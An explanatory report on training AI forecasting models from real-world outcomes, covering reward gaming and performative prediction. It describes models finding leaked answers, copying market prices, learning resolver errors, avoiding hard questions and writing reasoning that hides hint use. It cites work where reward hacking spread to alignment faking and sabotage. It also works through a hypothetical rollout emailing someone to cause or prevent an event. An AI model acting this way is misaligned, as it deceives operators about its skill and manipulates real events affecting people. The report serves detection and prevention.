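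Questions that end in yes can easily resolve sooner than those that end in no. If a question asks whether a company will announce a merger by Friday, an announcement makes news immediately, while the lack of one may never be reported. Suppose a system asks 1,000 questions, of which 40% end in yes. If 80% of the yes cases but only 50% of the no cases have resolved by collection time, about 52% of the resolved questions will be yes cases.

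| | All questions | Resolved in time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 320 |
| No | 600 | 300 |
| Share that end in yes | 40% | 52% |

In the model's training data, 52% of events happen. In general, the missing answers multiply the odds of a yes by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A model that learned perfectly from these questions would assign 15% to an event with a 10% chance and 79% to one with a 70% chance. Testing it on other questions that resolved in time would not reveal the error, because the test would contain the same excess of yes answers.

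The most reliable remedy is to delay training on a batch until nearly all its questions have resolved. If that takes too long, the trainer can follow a sample of questions to the end, measure what share of yes and no cases resolve in time, and weight the resolved questions to compensate. In the example, each yes would count 1.25 times and each no twice, which restores the original 400 and 600. Neither method helps with events that organizers cancel. Han and colleagues do not report how the missing questions eventually resolved, so it is unknown whether FutureWorld's models learned this kind of bias.

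### Grading the reasoning instead of waiting

Another way to avoid delay is to reward good research before the outcome is known. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model called DeepForecaster this way. The model works in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes a short summary of its findings and clears the rest from its context. A second language model grades every stage on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward is between 0 and 1, or −1 for serious faults such as invented facts.

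Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. They checked 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without. Thirty questions are too few to establish this, but the result is consistent with how much chance affects a single outcome.

On 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.198. Fine-tuning it to work in stages lowered the score to 0.192, and adding the graded rewards lowered it further, to 0.151 with PPO and 0.176 with GRPO. On 126 Polymarket questions, the PPO version scored 0.147, close to the market's 0.134.

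When Chai and colleagues gave one grade to a whole attempt instead of grading it in stages, PPO made the model worse than the untrained one on the Polymarket questions. Their main comparisons do not include a model trained on outcomes, so the results do not show whether grades or outcomes are the better reward. Grading also depends on an AI judge, and one of the main attractions of learning from outcomes was that it did not need one.

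### From one-day questions to questions that take months

Questions that resolve within a day allow frequent updates, but they may teach the model the wrong skills. To forecast tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, a model mostly needs to find the latest weather forecast and read the question carefully, but to forecast whether a government will fall within six months, it has to consider several ways events could unfold and how often similar governments have survived. A model trained only on one-day questions might learn to rely too heavily on the latest figure.

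Neither live system was tested on this directly. Han and colleagues trained and tested theirs on one-day questions. EvoForesight was trained on one-day questions and did well on FutureX, but FutureX questions are about the coming week, and EvoForesight's ranking reflects the whole system, not just the training.

There is some evidence that a test at one forecasting horizon can miss a weakness at a longer one. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in two research set-ups, its own and one supplied by the model's developer. The two tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the developer's set-up had a worse Brier score, 0.154 against 0.145. The set-ups differed in the software around the model, not in its training.

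An operator should test a trained model on questions that take at least as long to resolve as those its users will ask. A good experiment would train a model only on questions that resolve in a day and compare it with the original on questions that resolve in a day, a month and three months. Until someone runs it, gains on one-day questions are evidence only about short-term forecasting.

### Replaying long questions

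A replay environment takes a model through past events one date at a time, so the model can practice on long-running questions without waiting for them to resolve. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 Polymarket events, each lasting more than a week. The model forecasts each event on several dates, usually three to ten. On each date, it can search only the news published by then, and the environment can score its forecast immediately. All the training events closed before March 2026, when the first test events opened.

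For 12 models that could search the news, forecasts improved as each event went on. Their average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the opening third to 0.606 in the closing third, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Without search, the average score barely changed. Notes carried over from earlier dates reduced the cost of research but improved the Brier score for only six of the 12 models. The best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498.

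Ye, Wang and colleagues also used the environment for training, but without outcome rewards. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the research and forecasts of a much larger one. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.924 to 0.749 (95% confidence interval for the improvement: 0.139 to 0.214). Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model went from much worse than this baseline to slightly better. After training, it also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, so much of what it learned may have been to do more research.

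Ye, Wang and colleagues removed events from this environment if the market gave a probability near 100% to the answer that turned out to be right. Events where the market gave a similar probability to a wrong answer could stay. If the market gives 97% to the favourite in 100 events and is well calibrated, the rule could remove the 97 that the favourite won and leave the three that it lost. A model trained on the remaining outcomes could learn to distrust strong evidence, much as it can learn the wrong base rate when outcomes are missing.

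Replay is also only as realistic as its tools. According to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, data feeds such as Google Trends and share prices are the easiest to cut off at a past date, and they look the same as their live versions. Because the events are over, replay cannot show how a model's forecasts would have changed them.

### How deployed forecasters improve now

Most AI systems are deployed with fixed weights, as Chen and colleagues note, and improve when their developers release a new version. Outside FutureWorld and EvoForesight, the closest known example of live training is UniPat AI's Echo. Han and colleagues describe it as training on a daily cycle of live questions, but with rewards for the quality of its process rather than for outcomes.

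FutureSearch, a company with a deployed forecaster, developed its agent mostly by replay, testing it on a benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions with a frozen copy of the relevant web pages. A full run costs about $2,000 and returns scores within hours. The developers compare each change with the existing system on identical questions, and use live tournaments as an independent check. At the time of the company's report, the agent ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. FutureSearch keeps the details of its agent private, but in the process it describes, people decide which changes to keep.

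Its figures also show that a daily training loop would be hard to supervise. FutureSearch's lead of 0.010 over the next-best agent has a margin of error of about 0.003, based on 1,810 questions. FutureWorld resolves about 320 questions a day, which would give a margin of about 0.007, so an operator could easily miss a real change of 0.005 in either direction. Reducing the margin to 0.003 would take nearly six days of questions, and by then a system that trains every evening would have updated the model five more times.

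## Checking whether the model is gaming the questions

Training on outcomes can improve a model's Brier score without making it better at forecasting. The model may have found the answers, copied another forecaster or learned the resolver's habits. An operator needs to check for each of these separately.

| How the model gains reward | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Finds or remembers a leaked answer | Near-certain, correct forecasts on questions that the market considered open | Date the facts in its evidence, and compare events before and after its knowledge cutoff |
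| Learns to search for pages that contain the answer | Its queries shift towards results, winners and final figures | Give the old and new versions the same stored evidence |
| Copies a market price | Its forecast follows the price when there is no other news | Change the price in the evidence and run it again |
| Learns the resolver's mistakes | It scores well against the resolver but worse against a human check | Have someone else resolve a sample |
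| Avoids hard questions | It declines more often when the outcome is uncertain | Score every question it received |

None of this requires an intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

### Answers that leak into the evidence

Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later news. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. At least one page contained important information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 when based on leak-free pages and 0.10 when based on the leakiest pages. That difference is about twice the improvement from training in Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label*.

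Leaked answers are easy to miss. A publisher may update an old article, or a list of related stories may show later headlines. Some pages have the wrong date, and sometimes the absence of information reveals the answer.

Better filtering removes most leaks but not all. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 137 still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If a forecaster reads 20 results per question and the leaks are spread at random, about 24% of questions will include at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster around heavily covered events, which would lower that share, but an operator should still measure leakage per question as well as per result.

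An automated check for leaks is practical to run on every batch. *LEAP* (2026) compares each page's timestamp with the cutoff and searches the text for wording that suggests the page was written after the event. It found no leaks in its stored evidence. But timestamps can be wrong, so someone should still read a sample of the pages.

A model can also remember answers from its original training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments used to train a 120-billion-parameter model, including some for forecasting and trading. In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which suggests that it remembered some results. In an insurance simulator, Zarov and colleagues altered the historical storms slightly so that the model could not recognize the season.

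Altering a news event that way would change the question, so an evaluator has to compare the model's errors before and after its training cutoff. The later questions may be harder, so *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) adjusts the comparison for difficulty, for example by using the crowd's forecast at the time. Errors can also change gradually with distance from the cutoff as the model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date, so a gradual change is not evidence of remembered answers.

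### Learning to look for the answer

Training can make accidental leaks more frequent by reinforcing the searches that find them. Suppose a model makes four rollouts on a resolved question, and a search in one of them returns a page with the result. That rollout earns the highest reward, so GRPO makes similar queries more likely. Over many questions, the model can learn to look for leaks.

Zarov and colleagues removed the official solution from the project's version history in some coding environments, but one later audit found that the model had downloaded it from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. A trainer who blocks one route to the answers should expect the model to find others.

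EvoForesight avoids the problem by training only the agents that read its stored evidence, since those agents cannot influence what they see. Chen and colleagues also argue that leaked answers would have changed the reward much more than the modest gains they observed. That rules out widespread leakage but not a small amount. A model that is right 70% of the time could improve its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, the gain they report, by learning to use a leak in just over 4% of questions.

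Live questions are safe only if the outcome is still unknown when the model searches. A question due to resolve tomorrow might be about a match that ended this afternoon. An operator can catch such cases by having a separate search agent look for the result at forecast time, then dropping any question whose result it finds.

The operator can find out where a gain comes from by having the old and new models each forecast from the evidence the other collected. If both improve with the new model's evidence, the new model has become better at searching. A reviewer then has to read that evidence, because good research and a leak can produce the same improvement.

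### Telling the model not to use later information

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would use forbidden information when it improved their score. The agents built models to predict which hospital patients would die, and chose which patient data to use. Some of the data, such as the length of the stay, would not yet exist when a doctor needed the prediction. The table shows how many of ten runs used such data.

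| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Use only information available at admission | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same rule, with a warning about an audit | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Revise after an automatic checker reports violations | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

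The newer models followed the rule when they were given one, but ten runs is a small sample. A model that broke the rule in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a violation. Bao and colleagues also lack the full logs of the August runs. A simple algorithm with no language model chose the same forbidden data in all ten of its runs, so the score alone is enough to favor that data.

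The automatic checker traced where each piece of data came from. When Bao and colleagues gave the forbidden data misleading names, the checker still caught every violation, while a filter that looked for suspicious names caught none. But the checker relies on the agent's own account of its sources, so it would miss a false account. A forecasting system can avoid this weakness by having the search tool record each page's source and date.

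The main score may not show the problem. On one set of real hospital records, the forbidden data raised AUROC by only 0.07 but AUPRC, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, by 0.38.

### Copying the market

Copying a prediction market can improve a model's score more than learning to forecast does. On the Polymarket questions in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the market scored 0.151 and the best trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better). Copying the market price would have improved the untrained model's score by 0.064, about two and a half times the gain from training.

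Like other forecasting systems, FutureWorld does not block sites such as Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus, although it acknowledges that they can give agents "a substantial advantage". It leaves their effect on what the models learn as an open problem. Some of FutureWorld's improvement could therefore come from models getting better at finding and using prices.

Using the market price can reasonably be called research. The price is public, it was available before the event, and a careful human forecaster would look at it. A user who wants the most accurate probability is better off with a model that uses it.

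The argument against letting the model rely on market prices is that the user could have looked them up without it. A company asking whether its own product will launch on time has no market to consult, and a model that has mainly learned to find prices will be of little help. Levy found that training on the prices of heavily traded markets quickly improved forecasts on similar questions but carried over poorly to other types. Levy suspects that the models learned to find good forecasts online instead of reasoning independently. Those models were rewarded for matching prices, so the result may not hold for models rewarded on outcomes.

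Using a market price is reasonable when the product is supposed to give the best available forecast and shows the user where the number came from, but it is gaming the questions if the operator presents the score as evidence of independent judgment. The operator can measure how much the model relies on market prices by testing it with market sites blocked and then allowed, and by testing it separately on questions that have no market.

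The operator can test how much the model relies on the market price by changing the price in the evidence. If raising the displayed price from 40% to 60% moves the forecast from 42% to 58%, the model is giving the price about 80% of the weight. The operator should also search the evidence for articles that quote the odds, since blocking market sites does not remove those articles.

Subtracting the market's score from the model's reward does not discourage copying the market price under GRPO. Every rollout on the same question loses the same amount, so the rollouts' advantages stay the same. To teach independent forecasting, the trainer has to hide the price or use questions without a market.

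### The resolver is part of the reward

A model trained on outcomes learns from the resolver's record of them. Random mistakes in that record slow learning, but the model learns to repeat consistent ones.

A language model that resolves questions by searching the news might answer no whenever it finds no report of an event. If 30% of the events happen and the resolver misses a third of them, it will record only 20% as yes. A forecasting model that learns perfectly from those labels will forecast 20% on average, and will look well calibrated as long as the same resolver labels the test questions.

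A resolver built on the same language model as the forecaster may misread a question in the same way, which would reward the misreading. FutureWorld's lookup programs reduce this risk, and the system discards any answer it cannot reliably match to the question.

Zarov and colleagues also had to check their graders. They fixed wrong grades or broken tasks in 34 environments, and failures of language-model graders in 11. They warn that a wrongly recorded zero is worse than a lost result, because the model trains on it as if it were a real score. These errors can also depend on how the model behaves, in which case they bias training instead of averaging out.

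An operator can estimate the damage from gaming by having people resolve a random sample of questions without seeing the original answers or the forecasts. If the model's forecasts consistently match the automatic resolver's answers on questions where people reached a different answer, this suggests that the model has learned the resolver's mistakes.

Some questions have no clear answer to check. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the bet required. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A model trained on the result learns partly how the voters read the wording. Two resolvers working independently can identify such questions before they enter training.

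### When someone changes the source

A resolver can also follow its rules and still be wrong because someone has altered its source. In November 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by mid-month. It relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, which Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* describes as widely trusted.

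404 Media reported that a 15 November edit to the map showed a false Russian advance as the bet was being resolved, and that the advance later disappeared. According to a copy of the rules on Struct, a data site, the answer was yes if any part of a particular intersection was shaded red by the deadline. Losing the territory later would not change the result, so even a brief edit could settle the bet.

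ISW called the edit unauthorized. According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025), ISW said the edit was made overnight into 16 November and that the institute removed it before the next day's updates. Responsible Statecraft says a staff member apparently made the edit, and notes that ISW's statement did not mention gambling. The timing suggests a link to the bet but does not prove one.

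One false answer like this can do a lot of damage in training. A forecast of 2% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004 if the question resolves no and 0.9604 if it resolves yes. A false yes therefore adds as much penalty as about 2,400 forecasts of 2% on questions that correctly resolve no, and it rewards rollouts that gave the event a higher probability.

The Institute for the Study of War now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing and another when the changes are final. A resolver should wait for the final version, confirm surprising results with a second source, and keep the original page so someone can correct the label later. The operator must also be able to undo any update that used a false label.

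In this case a person changed the source. A forecasting model that can only search and read cannot do the same, but one that can edit web pages or post online might. The simplest protection is to give the model no write access to anything the resolver reads.

### Choosing easy questions

A model that can choose its questions can improve its average score by avoiding uncertain ones. Suppose 50 events each have a 50% chance of happening and another 50 each have a 95% chance. A forecaster that reports exactly those probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.149. If it skips 25 of the events with a 50% chance, its expected score improves to 0.115 without any learning.

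Training systems such as FutureWorld and EvoForesight give the model little opportunity to game the questions, because the forecaster does not choose them. A deployed assistant has more freedom, since it can decline to answer or suggest a version of the question that is easier to forecast. OpenForecaster's early tendency to answer "Unknown" was a mild form of such gaming.

A model should sometimes decline to answer, so operators should not ban refusals. An operator can instead score each refusal on a yes-or-no question as a 50% forecast, which carries a penalty of 0.25. An honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that, so the model gains nothing by refusing. Another option is to set a minimum share of questions that the model must answer. Bao and colleagues required 80% in their hospital tests, so that an agent could not raise its score simply by referring the hardest cases to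 a doctor.

### Reasoning written to fit the answer

A model can use a leaked answer and still write a convincing argument for it. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the correct answers to maths problems in what looked like problem ID numbers. Models trained on these problems learned to use the hidden answers while writing plausible working that did not mention them.

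The researchers replaced the hint with a wrong answer to check whether a model had used it. If the model then got the problem wrong, it had been relying on the hint. The price-change test for market copying works the same way, and an operator can test a suspected leak similarly.

Having a language model read the reasoning to spot this kind of cheating was much less reliable. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 10% on coding problems and 40% on logic puzzles. The researchers' own method, which uses how training on each response would change the weights of the model being checked, scored about 80% on both. It requires access to those weights, and the researchers did not test it on forecasts.

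The model's written reasoning is more useful when it does mention later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the reasoning into separate claims, dates each claim and estimates how much it moved the forecast. This method distinguishes a harmless mention of a later event from one that decided the answer, but it cannot detect a leak that the model never wrote down.

Grading can encourage the same problem. If a judge knows that an event happened, a confident argument for it looks better than one that gave proper weight to the reasons it might not happen. A model trained on those grades learns to write one-sided arguments. EvoForesight avoids this by hiding the outcome from its judge.

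Hiding the outcome from the judge may not keep it from biasing the grades if the judge learned it during its own training or the agent's notes reveal it. An operator can test for this bias by showing the judge the same reasoning twice, once with the true outcome and once with the opposite. If the grades differ much, the outcome is influencing them, and the judge should not see outcomes during the agent's training.

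### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after learning to game real coding environments, a model also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work.

The researchers first taught the model about ways to cheat, through training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks where it could use them. Standard safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in chats, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. With the third, the model still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but the bad behaviour did not spread.

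That last result suggests that the spread depends on whether the model treats the shortcut as wrongdoing. If so, using a market price that the instructions allow is unlikely to cause the spread. Getting around a block on later news, or tampering with a resolver, is closer to the coding cheats. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve forecasting.

An unenforced rule could be worse than no rule. If the instructions forbid using market prices but the search tool still returns them, the model earns more reward by disobeying. The trainer should either block the prices or openly allow them.

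*Avalon-M1* provides weak evidence on the same question. The model found many ways to cheat in its training environments, although Zarov and colleagues kept fixing them. Throughout training, its agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of three test scenarios, they became less likely to report problems to people. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports. Their experiments do not show whether the cheating contributed.

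An operator who finds that a forecaster has been gaming its reward should go back to a version from before the gaming began, fix the environment and train again. Penalizing the current model might only teach it to hide the gaming. Before deployment, the operator should also compare the model with its untrained version on honesty and agentic tasks unrelated to forecasting.

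## Checking whether the model gains by influencing outcomes

Leaks, copied prices and resolver errors can improve a model's score without affecting the event. A model can also improve its score by changing what happens. The recorded outcome is then correct and the evidence is clean, so the checks for gaming will not catch it.

Mathematical work shows that proper scores can reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts, and simple simulated learners have done something similar. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model trained on outcomes learns to influence them. The forecasting models that researchers have trained so far had almost no way to do so.

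### When the report moves the event

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing performative prediction into machine learning in 2020. The name comes from "performative utterance", a term in philosophy for a statement that does something by being said, such as a promise.

Suppose that reporting a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate report is 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after it has affected the event.

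| Report | Probability after the report | Score from chance | Score from error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The expected score is 0.30 − 0.1p, where lower is better, so raising the report p always improves it. The best report is therefore 100%, which overstates the event's probability by 20 percentage points and makes the event 20 points more likely than the accurate report would.

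Normally the forecaster can reduce only the error part of the score. Here it can also reduce the chance part by pushing the event towards certainty, which lowers the score by more than the forecaster's error raises it.

The log score has the same weakness, but it is milder because the score penalizes confident misses so heavily. In this example, the report with the best expected log score is about 82%, which makes the event's actual probability 71%.

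### How far the best report can be from the truth

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score, there is a situation with exactly one accurate forecast in which some inaccurate forecast scores better. They also show that if the effect of forecasts on events varies smoothly and is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it lies at the edge of the range of possible forecasts.

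The error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event's probability. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, their bound limits the error to the strength of that influence multiplied by the reported probability's distance from 50%. If each 10-point rise in the forecast raises the event's probability by two points, the strength is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. In the table, the accurate forecast stays at 60% while the strength varies.

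| Effect of a 10-point rise in the forecast | Best-scoring report | Actual probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 2 points | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 4 points | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 5 points | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

When the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the forecaster gains less than 0.001 by exaggerating, which is negligible compared with the noise in real outcomes. The gain becomes serious only when people respond strongly to the forecast.

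Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible answers and 948 randomly chosen patterns of influence. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring set of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. Forecasts in these simulations usually had a strong effect on events, so the figures are not estimates for a real forecaster.

Sometimes several different forecasts would each prove accurate if published. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, against 0.24 for the 60% forecast, so the AI scores equally well whether the bank is likely to survive or fail. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected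 score, 0.054, because publishing it would make the chance of a run 94.6%.

There may also be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a simplified version of forecasting Covid-19. If the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%, people take precautions and prevent it. Otherwise they do nothing and it happens. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and a forecast of exactly 50% gets the best Brier score even though it makes the surge certain.

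### What training on past questions rewards

These results concern a forecaster that already chooses its reports to get the best score, including by changing events. Training may never produce such a forecaster. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

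Past questions give the model no incentive to influence outcomes. The outcome was settled before the rollout began, so nothing the model writes can change it. If an event had a 60% chance, a report of 100% scores worse on average than a report of 60%, however persuasive it would have been if published.

The labels can still reflect the effects of an older model's forecasts. In the first example, suppose a company's model gave its customers a forecast of 100%, and the event then happened 80% of the time. A new model trained on those outcomes learns to forecast 80%, which lowers the rate to 70%, and the next model learns to forecast 70%. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 60%, which removes the exaggeration.

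Retraining is less benign in the bank example. If the model starts by forecasting a 65% chance of a run, slightly more than 65% of similar banks fail, and retraining raises the forecast. The forecast eventually settles at 90%, where it is perfectly calibrated. If the model had started at 55%, it would have ended at 10%. Nothing rewarded the model for causing bank runs, and it would pass a calibration test.

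*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier research that found related problems in ordinary prediction systems. When people relied too heavily on a model's predictions and the model later trained on the results, its false alarm rate rose.

### One rollout that acts

In a live loop, a model could influence the outcome because it makes its forecast first. In Han and colleagues' FutureWorld, all four rollouts on a question receive the same outcome. The analysis below assumes that set-up and GRPO without the division by σ. Nobody has observed a model being trained to influence events this way, and FutureWorld gives its model no tool for doing so.

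In a hypothetical case, one of four rollouts can act, for example by emailing someone who could bring the event about. Without any action, the event has a 60% chance of happening, and the other three rollouts report 60%.

| What the rollout does | Outcome | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a yes and reports 95% | Yes | +0.118 |
| Causes a yes but reports 60% | Yes | 0 |
| Reports 95% without acting | Yes in 60% of cases | −0.092 on average |
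| Prevents the event and reports 5% | No | +0.268 |

In the first row, the acting rollout gets a reward of −0.0025 and the others get −0.16 each. The average reward is −0.1206, so the acting rollout's advantage is +0.118. GRPO therefore makes both the email and the confident forecast more likely.

In the second row, the action improves all four scores equally, so the rollout that acts gains nothing. A rollout gains from influencing the outcome only when it also uses its knowledge of the action in its forecast. A capable model would do this without any strategy, since a forecaster who has just arranged an event should expect it to happen.

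The third row shows why the model would learn to combine the action with the confident forecast, and not just become overconfident in general. Reporting 95% without acting worsens the average score. The 95% report improves it only if the action raises the event's probability above 77.5%, halfway between the two reports.

Preventing the event earns more than causing it in this example, because the other rollouts predicted that it would happen. Prevention may also be easier in practice, since a merger needs many people to agree and one of them can stop it.

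Training can only reinforce an action that the model tries at least once. FutureWorld produces 2,000 rollouts a day, so behaviour that occurs in one rollout in a thousand would occur about twice a day.

PPO gives less protection because its baseline is a learned prediction of the reward. If that prediction is the usual −0.24 and the model forces a yes outcome during the rollout while still reporting 60%, the reward is −0.16 and the advantage is about +0.08. PPO could reinforce the action even when the model doesn't adjust its forecast to account for it.

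The comparison within the group also limits what a model gains from publication alone. Suppose the operator publishes one of the four forecasts and the other three stay at the accurate 60%. An exaggerated published forecast earns a positive advantage on average only if the event's probability moves more than half as far as the forecast did. In the first example it moves exactly half as far, so a published report of 100% has an expected advantage of zero, although its expected Brier score is better than an honest report's. If the trainer divides by σ, however, the same report has an expected advantage of +1.04.

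### How a forecaster could affect events

A forecaster can influence an event through published forecasts, advice, trades or actions taken with tools. This matters for training if the model had any of these channels while its rewards depended on the outcome.

| System | What the forecaster could do | Influence on the outcomes used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by Mantic, Turtel, Chandak and Levy | Forecast past events | None |
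| FutureWorld and EvoForesight | Search the web about open questions | Almost none |
| FutureSearch's deployed agent | Publish forecasts or inform users | Possible, but people decide which changes to keep |

**Published forecasts** influence outcomes slowly and through many people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies planned around it for fear of falling behind. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress may likewise attract the money and talent that make them come true. A single forecast from a new model would rarely have that much authority.

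**Advice** can change the outcome it predicts because it reaches someone who can act on it. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the forecast to treat them less, their risk would have risen and the forecast would have been wrong.

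People may even respond to a prediction they have not seen. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants a box containing $1 and a second box containing either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. An AI had supposedly put $3 in the second box only if it predicted that they would take that box alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only the second. Yet 41 of 100 participants took only the second box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined its contents.

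In a further experiment with 201 people and five rounds, the supposed AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, entirely because people changed their behaviour. This was partly ordinary learning. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, the second box was always empty, and people gradually stopped choosing only that box. But an operator who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the model was improving.

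Trades change prices more easily than they change the events being predicted. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in randomly chosen markets on Manifold, a site where winnings could go to charity. Across 817 markets, they raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets that had more traders or a duplicate on another site.

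This doesn't show that bets can change the underlying events. It matters most for a model that learns to match market prices, because the price is the outcome it predicts. Such a model could buy shares to raise the price, forecast the higher price and be rewarded for being right.

### Five words on an earnings call

**Tool actions** are the most direct channel and can take very little effort, as a human example shows. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly results call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up on the call.

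Roberts (2025), in *Coinbase's latest run places Brian Armstrong among the great leaders*, reports that some people worried about the ethics while others found it funny. The episode differs from the false edit to the map of Ukraine because Armstrong really did say the words. A resolver that recorded yes for each word would have been correct, so checking its answers would have found no error.

AI forecasters already face questions like this. FutureWorld's daily benchmark includes one on what Google will say during its next earnings call, with 22 possible answers such as "YouTube" and "Anthropic". A model that can send messages, rather than only search, might try to influence the result by asking an employee to mention a product, or by submitting a question that is hard to answer without saying the word.

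### Experiments on learned influence

Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could either do its task as intended or gain by changing its future inputs. In one test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one number removed all the variation from the other at the next step, so the learner could make its next task easier by scoring worse on the current one.

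The second test was a game in which the learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next round. The learner was supposed to maximize only its current-round score, so it should never have cooperated.

The learners passed both tests under ordinary training. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its immediate results, but those that happened to improve their own future conditions scored better and were copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

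Even without any population, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the game in three of five runs, so copying was not the only cause. In those three runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and looked more valuable than it was.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more. The larger shift in interests appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the effect. Because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the simulation, the result shows that the training method can amplify such an effect but doesn't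 measure its size on real websites.

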